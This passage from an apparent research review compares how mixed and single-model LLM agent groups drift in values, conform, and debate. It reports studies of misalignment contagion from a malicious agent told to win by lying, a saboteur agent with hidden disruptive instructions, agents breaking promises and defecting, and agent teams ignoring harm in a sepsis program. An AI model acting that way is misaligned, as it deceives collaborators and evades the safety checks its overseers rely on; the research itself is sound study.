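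GPT-4.1's agents in favour of subsidies kept their side but became more extreme, moving from an average of +0.67 to +0.91, while their opponents stayed opposed. The two camps evidently failed to persuade each other, which is good for variety but would be bad if one of them were wrong.

The wording of the personas also matters a great deal. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues repeated the comparison with personas that had a point of view but no strong commitment to it. Without any discussion, the spread (standard deviation) of Claude Opus 5's agents fell from 0.47 to 0.14, while that of GPT-4.1's agents grew to 0.60. Discussion barely changed Claude Opus 5's final spread. The model therefore looks easily swayed by its peers with one set of personas, but loses its variety even without discussion when given the other.

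For three of the models, the best-fitting classical model of opinion included a weight that seems to represent how much of its own latest position an agent keeps. The weight was 0.92 for GPT-4.1, 0.70 for GPT-5.6-sol and 0.60 for Claude Opus 5, which matches their order in the table. The ranking of all six models by remaining spread was also fairly similar on a second topic, the four-day working week (rank correlation 0.83). When agents could choose whom to listen to, those on GPT-4.1 mostly chose peers who agreed with them, while those on GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 showed no such preference. In a mixed group, agents that hold firmly to their positions might therefore also hear less from the others.

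### Why giving way can be a virtue

The table does not rank the models by safety, so it doesn't show that GPT-4.1 is the safest. People don't agree on a right answer about car subsidies, and an agent that changes its mind after a good argument may be doing what its developer wants. In the shared workspace, the openness that lets an agent pick up a colleague's excuse for overspending also lets it accept a colleague's objection.

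*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) measured how 23 open models respond when their peers unanimously disagree with them on questions with right answers. Resistance is the share of correct answers a model keeps when its peers all assert a wrong one. Receptivity is the share of wrong answers it gives up when its peers all assert the right one. On a broad multiple-choice test, more accurate models tended to have higher resistance (a correlation of 0.67) but lower receptivity (−0.42).

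Prompts that asked for an immediate answer improved either resistance or receptivity but worsened the other. The strongest earlier method raised resistance by 7.9 percentage points but lowered receptivity by 15.3. Asking the model to reason step by step raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6, but only in subjects where the models could reliably work out the answer themselves. On hard science questions and factual recall, it had the same trade-off as the other prompts.

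Values are probably closer to the cases where telling agents to stand firm had a drawback, because an agent often cannot work out how much weight a value such as loyalty deserves. The models also followed wrong peers most when they were least able to check the answer, abandoning 23% of their correct answers on the multiple-choice test and 71% on factual recall. Telling agents to stand firm may therefore also make a badly behaved agent harder to correct.

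A model's size doesn't reliably predict how firmly it holds its position. Hussain and Nielbo found no relation between a model's number of active parameters and how often it followed a wrong group. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that models with up to 4 billion parameters followed wrong peers about 28% of the time, compared with 10% for medium-sized models and 7% for large ones. These results are fairly easy to reconcile, since Hussain and Nielbo tested no models below 14 billion total parameters, and most of the difference is below that size. But De Marzo and colleagues found the opposite, with larger models giving way more, so the experimental set-up evidently matters too.

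### Susceptibility on questions of value

For mixed groups, the most useful figures are the susceptibilities that Liu and colleagues measured with ValueFlow, because they concern values and cover five models. Each one is the slope s of a fitted line,

y = s·x̄ + c

where x̄ is the average score of the answers an agent read and y is its own score. (They call the slope β, which is not the conformity strength of the previous section.)

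| Model | Average susceptibility over 56 values |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.605 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.562 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.452 |
| GPT-4o | 0.408 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.325 |

If stubbornness is 1 minus susceptibility, it is 0.395 for Gemma and 0.675 for Llama. In an even mixture of the two, the formula for mixed chains would give Llama's values 63% of the weight.

Susceptibility varied widely from value to value. On Qwen3-8B, agents held firmly to values such as true friendship and self-discipline but were easily moved on preserving their public image or being influential. Of the four broad groups in Schwartz's theory, the one concerned with the welfare of others had the lowest average susceptibility, at 0.447. This is mildly reassuring, since drift in those values would be the least welcome.

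Small differences in susceptibility compound when answers pass through several layers of agents. If each layer passes on a fraction s of a disturbance, five layers leave 90% of it at s = 0.98 but only 0.2% at s = 0.28. When Liu and colleagues tested values at these two levels, the more susceptible value stayed displaced from layer to layer, while the less susceptible one soon returned towards its baseline. They also tested a small writing team with a planner, a drafter and a reviser. The effect of an instruction given only to the planner reached the final text almost undiminished for both values they tried.

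Liu and colleagues found that the agent followed the five earlier answers further when those answers differed more from one another but had nearly the same average score. They created this variety by giving one model different prompts, so the evidence about mixed groups is indirect. It suggests that agreement among different-sounding peers may be more persuasive than the same view repeated by near-copies.

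Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, measured influence on simpler judgments, such as whether a sentence is sarcastic. An agent saw one dissenting peer's answer and explanation, then decided again. Gemma 3 27B was again the most easily moved, scoring 0.78 to 0.89 on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (it always switches), although it answered very consistently when alone. Influence depended more on the listener than on the speaker, with average scores having a standard deviation of 0.19 between models as listeners and 0.10 between models as speakers. This supports the theory's focus on how stubborn each learner is.

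But a model's susceptibility can change with its prompt. When Laustsen and colleagues removed Qwen-2.5-72B's own earlier answer from its prompt, Llama-3.3-70B's influence on it rose from 0.13 to 0.76, while the same change hardly affected Llama. An agent may therefore be far harder to move when it has a good record of its own views. Estimates from different methods also aren't comparable. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* reports a susceptibility of 0.82 for GPT-4o mini and 0.98 for Mistral Large, but its scale measures how weakly an agent stays attached to its initial belief.

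### Bad company

In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) studied groups with one malicious member. Three copies of a model played five rounds of a game such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does best by betraying a partner who cooperates. The copies exchanged short messages before each decision. Before and after the game, an agent answered yes-or-no questions that measure traits such as agreeableness and Machiavellianism.

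In some games, all three players had an ordinary prompt saying they were competitive game players. In others, one player had the ordinary prompt, one was told to value honesty and the well-being of others, and one was told to win by any means, including lying. The table gives the ordinary player's average change, in percentage points, in four antisocial traits.

| Model | With two other ordinary players | With one benevolent and one malicious player |
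|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | +10.5 | +35.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +13.5 | +22.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +0.3 | +1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −7.8 | −6.5 |

The games without a malicious player had no solo control, so their figures combine the effect of the peers with the effect of playing a competitive game. The difference between the two columns is better evidence of contagion, and it is large for Llama and moderate for DeepSeek. The malicious player seems to have influenced both models more than the benevolent one did, but that may be partly because the games' rewards made betrayal tempting and the ordinary prompt mentioned only competition.

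Reminding agents of their instructions made matters worse. When Chang and colleagues repeated the system prompt before every turn, Llama's Machiavellianism score rose by 45 points instead of 36, and Qwen's rose by 7 instead of falling by 8. When they added statements the model had agreed with before the game, such as that one should treat people with kindness and respect, Llama's score rose by only 4 points. The original instructions apparently didn't cover the good conduct the agents were losing.

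Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, tested larger groups of 104 agents, with every agent in a group running on the same model. They told five agents in each group to hold extreme political views and never change them. The average rating moved towards the extremists by 2.8 to 2.9 points on a seven-point scale with GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus, but by only 0.9 points with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

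The extremists may not have caused all of this. In a financial-crisis scenario, ratings shifted by 2.80 points with one extremist and 2.83 with ten. Chen and colleagues measured these shifts against a survey taken before any interaction, and agents that read about failing banks might well have become more alarmed without any extremists. A comparison with a group that talked without extremists would show whether one is enough to cause the shift.

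### Groups can fail without imitation

A group can behave worse than a single agent even if its members never copy each other. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of this to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem for someone else. Within each team in the study, all the agents ran on the same Claude model.

One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. A single agent wrote the whole program, while in a team, a manager divided the work among eight programmers. The programmers couldn't message each other, so bad values had little opportunity to spread between them.

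With some models, the team's program nevertheless caught far fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, and about 35 for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1. On a second task, a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 for the other models. So neither a model's capability nor its result on another task predicted how a team of its copies would do.

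To find the cause, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often. In the sepsis task, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average, but only 4 points higher once the analysis adjusted for these behaviours. Diffusion of responsibility would then explain 84% of the gap. The labelling model knew how each run had ended, which may have biased its labels even though it had to quote evidence. For the recommender, the results consistently supported this explanation for only one of the five models.

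The most reliable remedy was to make one programmer responsible for the whole program's safety, let that programmer change any file, and have the manager write down the safety requirements. Having programmers review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems.

Mixing models would not by itself give any agent this responsibility. A mixed group might benefit if one model were more inclined to test work outside its own assignment, but that benefit would not come from models correcting each other by argument or resisting imitation. An experiment on mixed teams therefore needs to keep the roles the same in every group, or it may attribute an effect of the roles to the models.

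### Are the worse-behaved models also the more stubborn ones?

In the theory of mixed chains, a group drifts away from its mixture baseline only if the models' stubbornness is correlated with their values. Suppose Llama-3.3-70B scored 8 on honesty in a group of its own copies, and Gemma 3 27B scored 4. With the stubbornness estimated above, an even mixture would settle at about 6.5, half a point better than the baseline of 6. If the two scores were swapped, the mixture would settle at 5.5.

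None of these studies directly measures the connection between a model's own leaning and its stubbornness, but ValueFlow could be used to do so. As in the chains of rephrased texts, a model's own leaning is the attractor of its fitted line, c/(1 − s). If c = 3 and s = 0.5, the leaning is 6. Researchers could estimate the leaning and stubbornness of many models from the same data and check whether the two are correlated.

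The evidence so far is limited and mixed. Qwen3-8B held firm on values that concern the welfare of others, which is encouraging because it suggests that training may make good values harder to shift than other values. The discussions of car subsidies are more worrying, because the older GPT-4.1 kept its position while the newer GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 gave way. If newer models are also better behaved, a group that mixes old and new models would drift towards the older, worse-behaved ones. But Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues didn't measure how well the models behave, and Claude Sonnet 5, which is also new, mostly kept its position.

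A model may also resist drift in one setting and give way easily in another. Llama-3.3-70B was the hardest to sway of the five models that Liu and colleagues tested, but the easiest of the four in Chang and colleagues' games. It might steady the others in a mixed group that discusses its principles, yet be the first to follow a bad example in one that competes for a budget.

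## Mixed and single-model groups compared on questions of value

Few experiments have compared groups of different models with groups of copies of a single model on questions of value. Most of these measured variety, which can change without any value drift. Drift appears as a change in alignment, meaning how close each agent stays to the values it is supposed to have. A mixed group can do better on one of these measures and worse on the other.

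### Answering as people from five countries

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Alignment*, measured diversity and alignment with 223 questions from the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire on subjects such as religion, trust and migration. In their main experiments, five agents answered as typical respondents from Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand. Every model received the same prompts and questions, and the agents answered separately. Diversity is the average distance between two agents' sets of answers. Alignment is 100 minus the average distance between an agent's answers and the most common answers in its assigned country. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

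The most common human answers in the five countries have a diversity of 44.1. None of the 18 models reached that level when all five agents ran on the same model. Scores ranged from 20.4 for Qwen2.5-32B to 36.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer models often scored no higher than older ones. Some of this diversity was due to chance. When Xu and colleagues had five agents on one model all answer as Chinese respondents, diversity was still between 4.6 and 15.2, depending on the model.

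The researchers then scored all of the roughly 1.89 million ways to assign the 18 models to the five countries. The most diverse mixture was 1.65 points more diverse than the most diverse single-model group, closing about a fifth of the gap to the human figure. The best-aligned mixture beat the best-aligned single model by 1.51 points on alignment. A third mixture beat a comparable single-model group by 3.18 points on diversity and 1.21 on alignment.

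The agents in the mixtures had no contact, so these gains are not evidence that agents correct each other. A mixed group's alignment here is the average of its members' scores, so assigning models to countries at random would, on average, match the mixture baseline. The best mixture does better because it can use, for each country's agent, the model that best imitates people from that country. Picking the best of 1.89 million combinations also favours lucky answers.

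Some of the added diversity may not be cultural either. Suppose one model tends to answer 2 on a four-point question and another tends to answer 3, whatever nationality they are given. A Brazilian agent on the first model and a New Zealand agent on the second would differ by a point, even though nationality had no effect. Repeating the all-Chinese check with five different models would show how much of the diversity comes from differences between the models.

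Xu and colleagues tested interaction only in single-model groups. Each agent saw the other four agents' previous answers before answering again. After one round, diversity had fallen in every group tested, by 1.27 points on average, while alignment usually rose slightly. Four more rounds did not restore the lost diversity. If a mixed group lost as much, one round of interaction would cancel about three-quarters of the diversity gained from the most varied mixture. A mixed group might lose less, if different models' answers shift less than those of copies of one model, or it might lose more, because its answers have more room to converge.

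### What a near-zero correlation allows

Across the 18 single-model groups, diversity and alignment had a correlation of −0.12. Taken at face value, alignment accounts for only about 1.4% of the variation in diversity (the square of 0.12). But with only 18 groups, the estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.56 to 0.37. The data are therefore compatible with either a moderate trade-off or a modest tendency for the two to rise together.

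The two scores can't be fully independent. If every agent reproduced the most common answers in its country, alignment would be 100 and diversity would have to be 44.1. More generally, two agents can't be much closer together or further apart than the two countries they represent unless at least one of them is far from its own country's answers. Since both scores use the same distance, the triangle inequality gives

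|D − 44.1| ≤ 2(100 − A)

where D is diversity and A is alignment. An alignment of 98 would keep diversity between about 40 and 48. At an alignment of 75, the formula allows anything from 0 to 94.

This helps explain why fairly well-aligned groups can have so little diversity. If five agents all gave the same answers, midway between those of the five countries, their diversity would be zero, but their alignment would still be about 72. Xu and colleagues' Grok 3 group was somewhat like this, with high alignment and low diversity. The Gemini 2.5 Pro group was the most diverse but less well aligned, so some of its diversity came from agents whose answers were far from those of the people they were meant to represent.

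Measuring variety is therefore a poor way to check for value drift. The correlation also compares one model with another, so it doesn't show how adding a second model to an existing group affects alignment.

### A different model for each priority

In *Preserving Disagreement*, Sela (2026) studied 120 simulated debates on two policy questions: how child welfare services should balance keeping families together with protecting children, and how cities should make housing affordable. In each debate, three agents each argued for one option. Seven other agents, the evaluators, then read the whole debate and ranked the options without seeing one another's rankings. Each evaluator represented a priority, such as security, simplicity or efficiency.

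In the single-model runs, Mistral-7B played every part. In the mixed runs, each evaluator used a different model of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the debaters' models changed too. The roles, options and format stayed the same. Sela measured how strongly the evaluators' first choices were concentrated on one option:

concentration = (v − 7/3) / (7 − 7/3)

where v is the number of first-choice votes for the leading option. The score is 100% if all seven agree and 14.3% if they split 3–2–2, the most even split possible. The table also converts the averages back into votes.

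| | Child welfare | Housing |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration, one model | 70.9% | 46.0% |
| Concentration, seven models | 46.1% | 22.9% |
| Average votes for the leading option, one model | 5.6 of 7 | 4.5 of 7 |
| Average votes for the leading option, seven models | 4.5 of 7 | 3.4 of 7 |

In both cases, mixing moved about one vote in seven away from the leading option. This rarely changed the outcome on child welfare, where intensive support for families won all 25 single-model runs and 32 of the 35 mixed runs. It changed the outcome much more often on housing, where public housing won 23 of the 25 single-model runs but only 12 of the 35 mixed runs. Rent control won 15 of the mixed runs, deregulation won 3, and 5 were ties.

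To check whether the evaluators were reasoning from their assigned priorities, Sela had Claude Sonnet 4 score each one's explanation from 0 to 1 for how well it fitted the priority, then gave less weight to the votes of evaluators with low scores. If the extra disagreement had come mainly from evaluators that lost track of their priorities, the reweighting should have moved concentration back towards the single-model level. On child welfare, concentration fell further, to 40.8%. On housing, it rose to 26.6%, still far below the single-model level of 46.0%, because the two priorities with the most coherent evaluators, efficiency and risk-taking, both favoured deregulation.

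Most of the added disagreement therefore seems to have remained after the check, but individual disagreements were less reliable. Sela listed pairs of priorities that should conflict, such as security and risk-taking. Both evaluators reasoned faithfully in only 55% of these pairs on child welfare and 45% on housing.

The study measured variety in both kinds of group, but it reports coherence, its closest measure of alignment, only for the mixed groups. It therefore can't show whether agents in mixed groups represented their priorities better or worse than copies of Mistral-7B did.

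The evaluators also never had to defend their rankings against each other. Sela dropped earlier designs in which the evaluators read each other's criticisms, because they gave up their positions too easily and agreed even more. The small models either kept or gave up their positions completely. The variety in the final design may depend on keeping the evaluators apart, which isn't possible for agents in a shared workspace.

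### How agents behave when they see each other's names

Agents did talk to each other in El Kandoussi (2026), *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, but the study measured their conversational style rather than their values. Across 208 runs, groups discussed practical projects such as developing a food-delivery app. Seven working models took part in the mixed groups, and the comparison groups had eight copies of Llama 3.3 70B. Two other language models labelled each message for behaviours such as taking the lead, agreeing and making technical proposals.

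El Kandoussi compared the agents' behaviour profiles using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two agents show the behaviours in the same proportions. The average was 0.56 in mixed groups and 0.85 in single-model groups. When the mixed agents saw one another's real model names instead of labels such as "Agent-A", their similarity rose to 0.77. They all made more technical proposals, and led and agreed less, but no model became dominant. In mixed groups with an empty system prompt, similarity was 0.89, so mixing models did not guarantee varied behaviour.

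The effect of names is probably the most useful result for operators, since real agents may well know which models the other agents run on. It is unclear why names matter, because they could suggest a company, a reputation or a size, and the experiment didn't separate these.

Unlike the groups of copies, the mixed groups also included an eighth agent, on a discontinued model, that posted only error messages. Other agents sometimes discussed its absence or took over its tasks. El Kandoussi's solo runs don't settle the matter, because an agent on its own has nobody to lead or agree with, so a low rate of these behaviours (4.2% of messages, against 64.3% in mixed groups) was to be expected.

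### Variety from weaker models

Replacing copies of one model with several models usually changes the group's average ability as well as its variety. A weaker agent may disagree with the rest because it misread the question or forgot its role, which adds variety but not a useful point of view.

In Sela's housing result, the mixed groups had a concentration of 22.9%. Seven evaluators choosing among three options at random would average 28.8%, so the mixed groups were more evenly divided than random voters. A measure of variety can therefore mislead, because on its own it barely distinguishes careful evaluators from random ones.

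The individual votes are better evidence that the housing disagreement wasn't random. The evaluator assigned to practicality chose public housing in 91% of the mixed runs, while the evaluators for efficiency and risk-taking each chose deregulation in 74%. Random voters would rarely be so consistent. But each role used the same model in every run, so these preferences might come from the models rather than their assigned priorities.

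Three evaluators had security as their priority but ran on different models. On child welfare, the Gemma evaluator's arguments followed that priority closely, with a coherence of about 0.97. One of the two Qwen evaluators scored about 0.59, and its arguments were often based on efficiency instead. Any disagreement between these two counts as variety, even though there would probably have been less of it if every evaluator had kept perfectly to its priority.

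Sela's use of Mistral-7B for all the single-model runs makes the comparison even harder to interpret, because that model had one of the lowest coherence scores when it played one role in the mixed groups. Changing to seven models may therefore have helped partly by replacing a weak one. Sela had also tested which model's vocabulary best suited each role and assigned the models accordingly, an advantage that the single-model groups lacked. El Kandoussi's comparison also uses copies of one model, so neither study has a mixture baseline.

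A fairer experiment would run a single-model group for every model in the mixture and rotate the models through the roles, as Roytburg and Ippolito did with personas. Comparing models of similar ability would also help, though these may share more mistakes and so provide less variety to test.

### Assigned values and specialist models

A study of "value diversity" may use only one model. In Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), *On the Dynamics of Multi-Agent LLM Communities Driven by Value Diversity*, every agent ran on Llama-3.1-70B. The researchers gave agents personas based on Schwartz's values, let groups of 4, 10 or 30 talk freely for 25 rounds, then asked them to propose rules for their community. Some groups had a balance of values, some had similar values, and others had no assigned values.

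Huang and colleagues conclude that value diversity makes values more stable, but that extreme variety causes instability. They surveyed the agents' values every five rounds but report no figure for stability, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. Their clearest figures concern the rules. Without assigned values, nearly 90% of the highest-rated proposals stressed consensus and the common good. With assigned values, this fell to 80%, and 16% stressed individual rights and fair procedure. This is evidence that assigning values made the proposals somewhat more varied, not about the effect of mixing models.

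In *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*, Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026) varied the models but kept their size and family the same. They placed 48 agents in a network and asked them whether each of 20 medical statements, such as a claim that a drug treats asthma, was correct. In each of ten rounds, every agent saw its neighbours' answers and then answered again. Some groups used only the general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B, while others also included Llama-3 models fine-tuned for fields such as medicine, chemistry or cybersecurity. In the main comparison, every agent had a randomly chosen job title.

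Consensus, the share of agents with the most common answer, rose by 3 to 4 percentage points in the general-purpose groups and by 17 to 19 points in the mixed ones. This is a large effect (1.41 standard deviations), but most of the general-purpose groups began in full agreement, so their consensus could not rise. The mixed groups began with an average consensus of 70% and, despite the larger increase, still ended with less agreement than the general-purpose groups.

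The mixed agents also changed their beliefs more from round to round (by half a standard deviation), and some had consistently more influence than others. So in this experiment, mixing made beliefs shift more while preserving some variety. Those shifts could be correction or contagion, depending on whether the agents moved towards the right answers, which consensus doesn't measure. Giving the specialists job titles that matched their training made no detectable difference to consensus.

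All the models came from one family and had the same size, so differences in ability are less of a problem here than in Sela's study, but the models also share much of their lineage. The experiment also tested medical facts, and values might spread differently.

### One badly behaved model in a mixed group

The most direct test of whether a group corrects a badly behaved model or copies it would place one such model among others and track them all. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, using a standard economic game. Five agents each receive 20 tokens per round and decide how many to put into a shared pool. The pool grows by 60% and is then divided equally. An agent gets back only 0.32 tokens for each token it contributes, so it always ends up with more by keeping everything. But if all five contribute everything, each ends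 the round with 32 tokens instead of 20.

Each game lasted 20 rounds, and contributing even one token counted as cooperation. When copies of the same model played together without communicating, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated in 100% of cases, GPT-4o in 99.7%, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 96%, DeepSeek V3 in 64%, Grok 3 in 16% and Qwen Plus in none. The researchers had not told any model to misbehave.

When agents could exchange public and private messages, cooperation rose to 95% in Grok groups and 62% in Qwen groups, although Qwen agents often broke their promises. These higher figures are the right baseline for the mixed groups, which could also exchange messages. Comparing the mixed groups with silent single-model groups would confuse the effect of mixing with the effect of communication.

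The table compares the mixed groups that had no manager to punish free-riders with rough mixture baselines. The baselines come from the published averages for groups that could talk and assume that Claude groups still cooperated every time.

| Group of five | Cooperation | Mixture baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude agents, one Qwen agent | 99.5% | About 92% |
| One agent on each model except Qwen | About 99% | About 98% |
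| Qwen and four other models, one agent each | About 80–91% | About 90–91% |

With four Claude agents, the group did about 7 points better than its baseline. Even if 99.5% is the rate for the whole group and Qwen caused every failure, Qwen contributed in at least 97.5% of rounds, compared with 62% among its own copies. This is fairly strong evidence of correction, because Claude had almost no room to improve and Qwen had a lot.

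The groups in the last row of the table did no better than their baseline, and the worst fell about 10 points below it. In those with both Qwen and Grok, both models' contributions fell towards zero by the twentieth round. Grok agents had contributed in 95% of cases in Grok-only groups that could talk, so Qwen's presence probably caused much of Grok's decline.

Seyedin and colleagues conclude that a group can contain one defector but not two, though their figures suggest that this depends on the other models in the group. In one mixed group with Qwen but not Grok, cooperation was at least 9 points lower without a manager than with one. A single Qwen agent was harmless among four Claude agents, but apparently not among one agent each of Claude, GPT-4o, Gemini and DeepSeek. Four copies of a well-behaved model may uphold a standard better than four different models that vary in how consistently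 they follow it. The exact differences are uncertain because there were only five games per set-up.

With an elected manager who could reward and punish, all six combinations of five models reached 99% to 100% cooperation. This shows that institutions can matter more than the choice of models, but it makes the managed groups less useful for testing whether different models correct each other without help.

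*OpenSocialJax* (2026) also shows how much the task matters. It compared mixed teams, in which five models controlled one agent each, with teams of copies of a single model in shared-resource games. In a game where agents had to spend time cleaning for everyone's benefit, the mixed team kept the shared resource going and collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude Opus 5.5's. Claude's own return fell sharply, while the models that cleaned least gained most. In an orchard that agents could exhaust by picking too much, the mixed team ran out of apples as quickly as the other models' teams did, and far sooner than the Claude team.

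One agent can clean for everyone, but an agent that picks fewer apples only leaves more for the others to pick. The mixed team can therefore ruin the orchard even if Claude behaves as well as before and no values drift. Researchers who measure only the group's results could mistake this for contagion.

### How many bad agents, and who notices them

Varying the number of badly behaved agents would show at what point their behavior spreads through the group instead of being corrected. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Human Values Matter* with 25 GPT-4o agents that worked, traded and sometimes attacked each other to survive. They removed benevolence, a concern for the welfare of people close to oneself, from 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the agents. The community's average population changed abruptly when about 25% of the agents lacked benevolence. Since every agent ran on GPT-4o,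 this threshold may not apply to groups that mix models.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) uses a design that could measure such a threshold between models. Six agents contribute to avoiding a shared disaster. One model plays one to five of the agents, and another plays the rest. Most models contributed about a fair share at every level of risk, even when there was none, so their behavior may depend little on the situation. The study also calculated what would happen if players copied whoever earned most. In a single group, the model that contributed least spread, and the group succeeded less often. In a larger population that mixed at random, a model that contributed exactly its fair share did best when the risk was moderate or high.

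Which model is the bad one may matter as well as how many agents run on it, since some models attract more attention than others. In Roytburg and Ippolito's mixed networks, agents on gpt-oss-20b received on average 1.42 times their share of comments, while those on Magistral-Small received less than their share. Both effects grew as the researchers added more models.

Other agents also have to recognize the problem and act on it. In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, Heo, Kim and Suh (2026) gave one of four agents in a cooking game a hidden instruction to disrupt the work, for example by promising to do one task and doing another. All four ran on GPT-5.4-mini. The others eventually blamed the right agent in 88% to 97% of games, depending on the kind of disruption, but teams recovered better when the message blaming the agent also explained what had gone wrong. In the hardest case, where the bad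 agent left ingredients in inconvenient places, only 31% of games included such a message.

Telling agents to look for a culprit helped in that hardest case, but it reduced performance by 37.5% in teams with no bad agent. A mixed group might notice different problems than a group of copies would, but if its members also distrust each other more, the distrust could slow their work in the same way.

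Heo and colleagues held the bad agent's conduct constant, so the other agents could work around it but not reform it. Seyedin and colleagues let every model change its conduct, but they counted contributions rather than measuring expressed values. Chang and colleagues measured values before and after their games, but used the same model for every player. Combining the last two designs would show whether Qwen's good conduct among Claude agents lasts after the game, or whether Qwen only conforms while the other agents are watching.

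## Debate between different models on questions with a right answer

Much of the research on how different models influence each other uses questions with right answers, such as maths problems, because anyone can check whether the group has corrected or corrupted an agent. A change from a wrong answer to a right one counts as correction, and the reverse counts as corruption. When an agent changes its view on loyalty or fairness, nobody can say for certain which has happened.

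Most of these experiments use a procedure called multi-agent debate. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, describe the usual version:

1. Each agent answers the question separately and explains its reasoning.
2. Each agent then reads the other agents' answers and reasoning, along with its own.
3. Each agent writes an updated answer, which may be the same as before. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a fixed number of rounds.
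4. The group's answer is the one that most agents give in the last round.

Suppose three agents answer 12, 12 and 15, and the right answer is 15. A vote now would give 12. If the third agent persuades one of the others, debate corrects the group's answer to 15. If the others persuade the third agent, the group's answer stays 12, and no agent holds the right answer any more.

How well debate seems to work depends heavily on what researchers compare it with. Debate often beats a single answer from one agent, but so does a vote among several agents that never talk. To find out what the talking adds, researchers need to compare debate with a vote on the agents' first answers, or with a vote on as many separate answers as the whole debate produced.

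### The case for mixing models

Early studies reported gains from mixing models. In *ReConcile* (2023), ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2 held a round-table discussion and stated their confidence. This beat earlier debate methods built on the same models across seven reasoning benchmarks, and the study found that using different models produced the largest gains. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) arranged models in layers, with each model reading all the answers from the layer before. Its mixture of open models scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of replies to open-ended instructions, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o.

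Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) made a more careful comparison in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, later retitled *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*. They ran four debate methods on nine benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. In the mixed version, each agent used either GPT-4o-mini or Llama-3.1-70B, chosen at random each time it wrote. The table shows average accuracy, with the mixture baseline calculated from the two single-model results.

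| Debate method | GPT-4o-mini only | Llama-3.1-70B only | Mixture baseline | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society of Mind | 74.3% | 69.9% | 72.1% | 76.7% |
| Exchange-of-Thought | 73.4% | 66.5% | 70.0% | 75.7% |
| ChatEval | 74.8% | 69.6% | 72.2% | 75.1% |
| AgentVerse | 75.7% | 68.4% | 72.1% | 74.0% |

All four mixed versions beat the baseline, by 2 to 6 points, and three of them also beat the better single-model version. For the first method, Zhang and colleagues traced much of the gain to questions that only one of the two single-model groups could solve, as one would expect if the models corrected each other.

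However, these comparisons don't include a vote on repeated answers from one model. Elsewhere in the study, on the seven benchmarks where voting was possible, such a vote with GPT-4o-mini averaged 80.4% and the best mixed debate averaged 80.0%. Mixing evidently improved debate, but from a fairly low starting level.

Other studies found smaller benefits. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), mixed groups of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters mostly scored between the worst and the best single-model groups. *Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling* (Yang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) combined Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on competition mathematics and found that accuracy settled near the harmonic mean of the members' individual accuracies. The harmonic mean is never higher than the ordinary average, so in this case mixing did not improve on the members' average accuracy.

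### Comparisons at equal cost

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, ran probably the fairest test of whether different models gain from debating. They formed 80 teams of three different open models, spanning a wide range of ability, and had each team debate for three rounds. The control was a vote on nine separate answers, three from each of the same three models, so both arms used the same models and produced the same number of answers.

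Over four tasks in mathematics and general knowledge, debate averaged 88.4% and the vote 89.4%, a deficit of 1.04 points for debate. Debate beat the vote in 83 of the 320 combinations of team and task. On a second set of problems, the deficit was 0.93 points. The exceptions were teams made up entirely of strong models, where debate beat the vote by 0.44 points, and teams of five agents on four different models, where the two methods tied. The deficit may therefore not apply to the most capable models, which this study didn't include.

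The mixed teams were still better at correcting mistakes. When the majority was wrong after the first round, they overturned it 63.7% of the time, compared with 42.9% for single-model teams. Some of this difference may reflect who was in the majority, since a strong member of a mixed team sometimes faces two weaker ones. Nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange. In ten of the mixed teams, average accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after one exchange and then stayed about the same for three more rounds.

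A wider audit by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, points in the same direction. It collected 474 comparisons from eight studies that tested multi-agent systems against repeated sampling or a system with a matched budget. The multi-agent system did not outperform the alternative in 74% of them and scored 4.2 points lower on average. The gap was only 1.2 points where the studies enforced a shared budget. Most of the studies were designed to question debate, so these figures don't represent the field as a whole. Most of the comparisons also don't test the effect of mixing different models.

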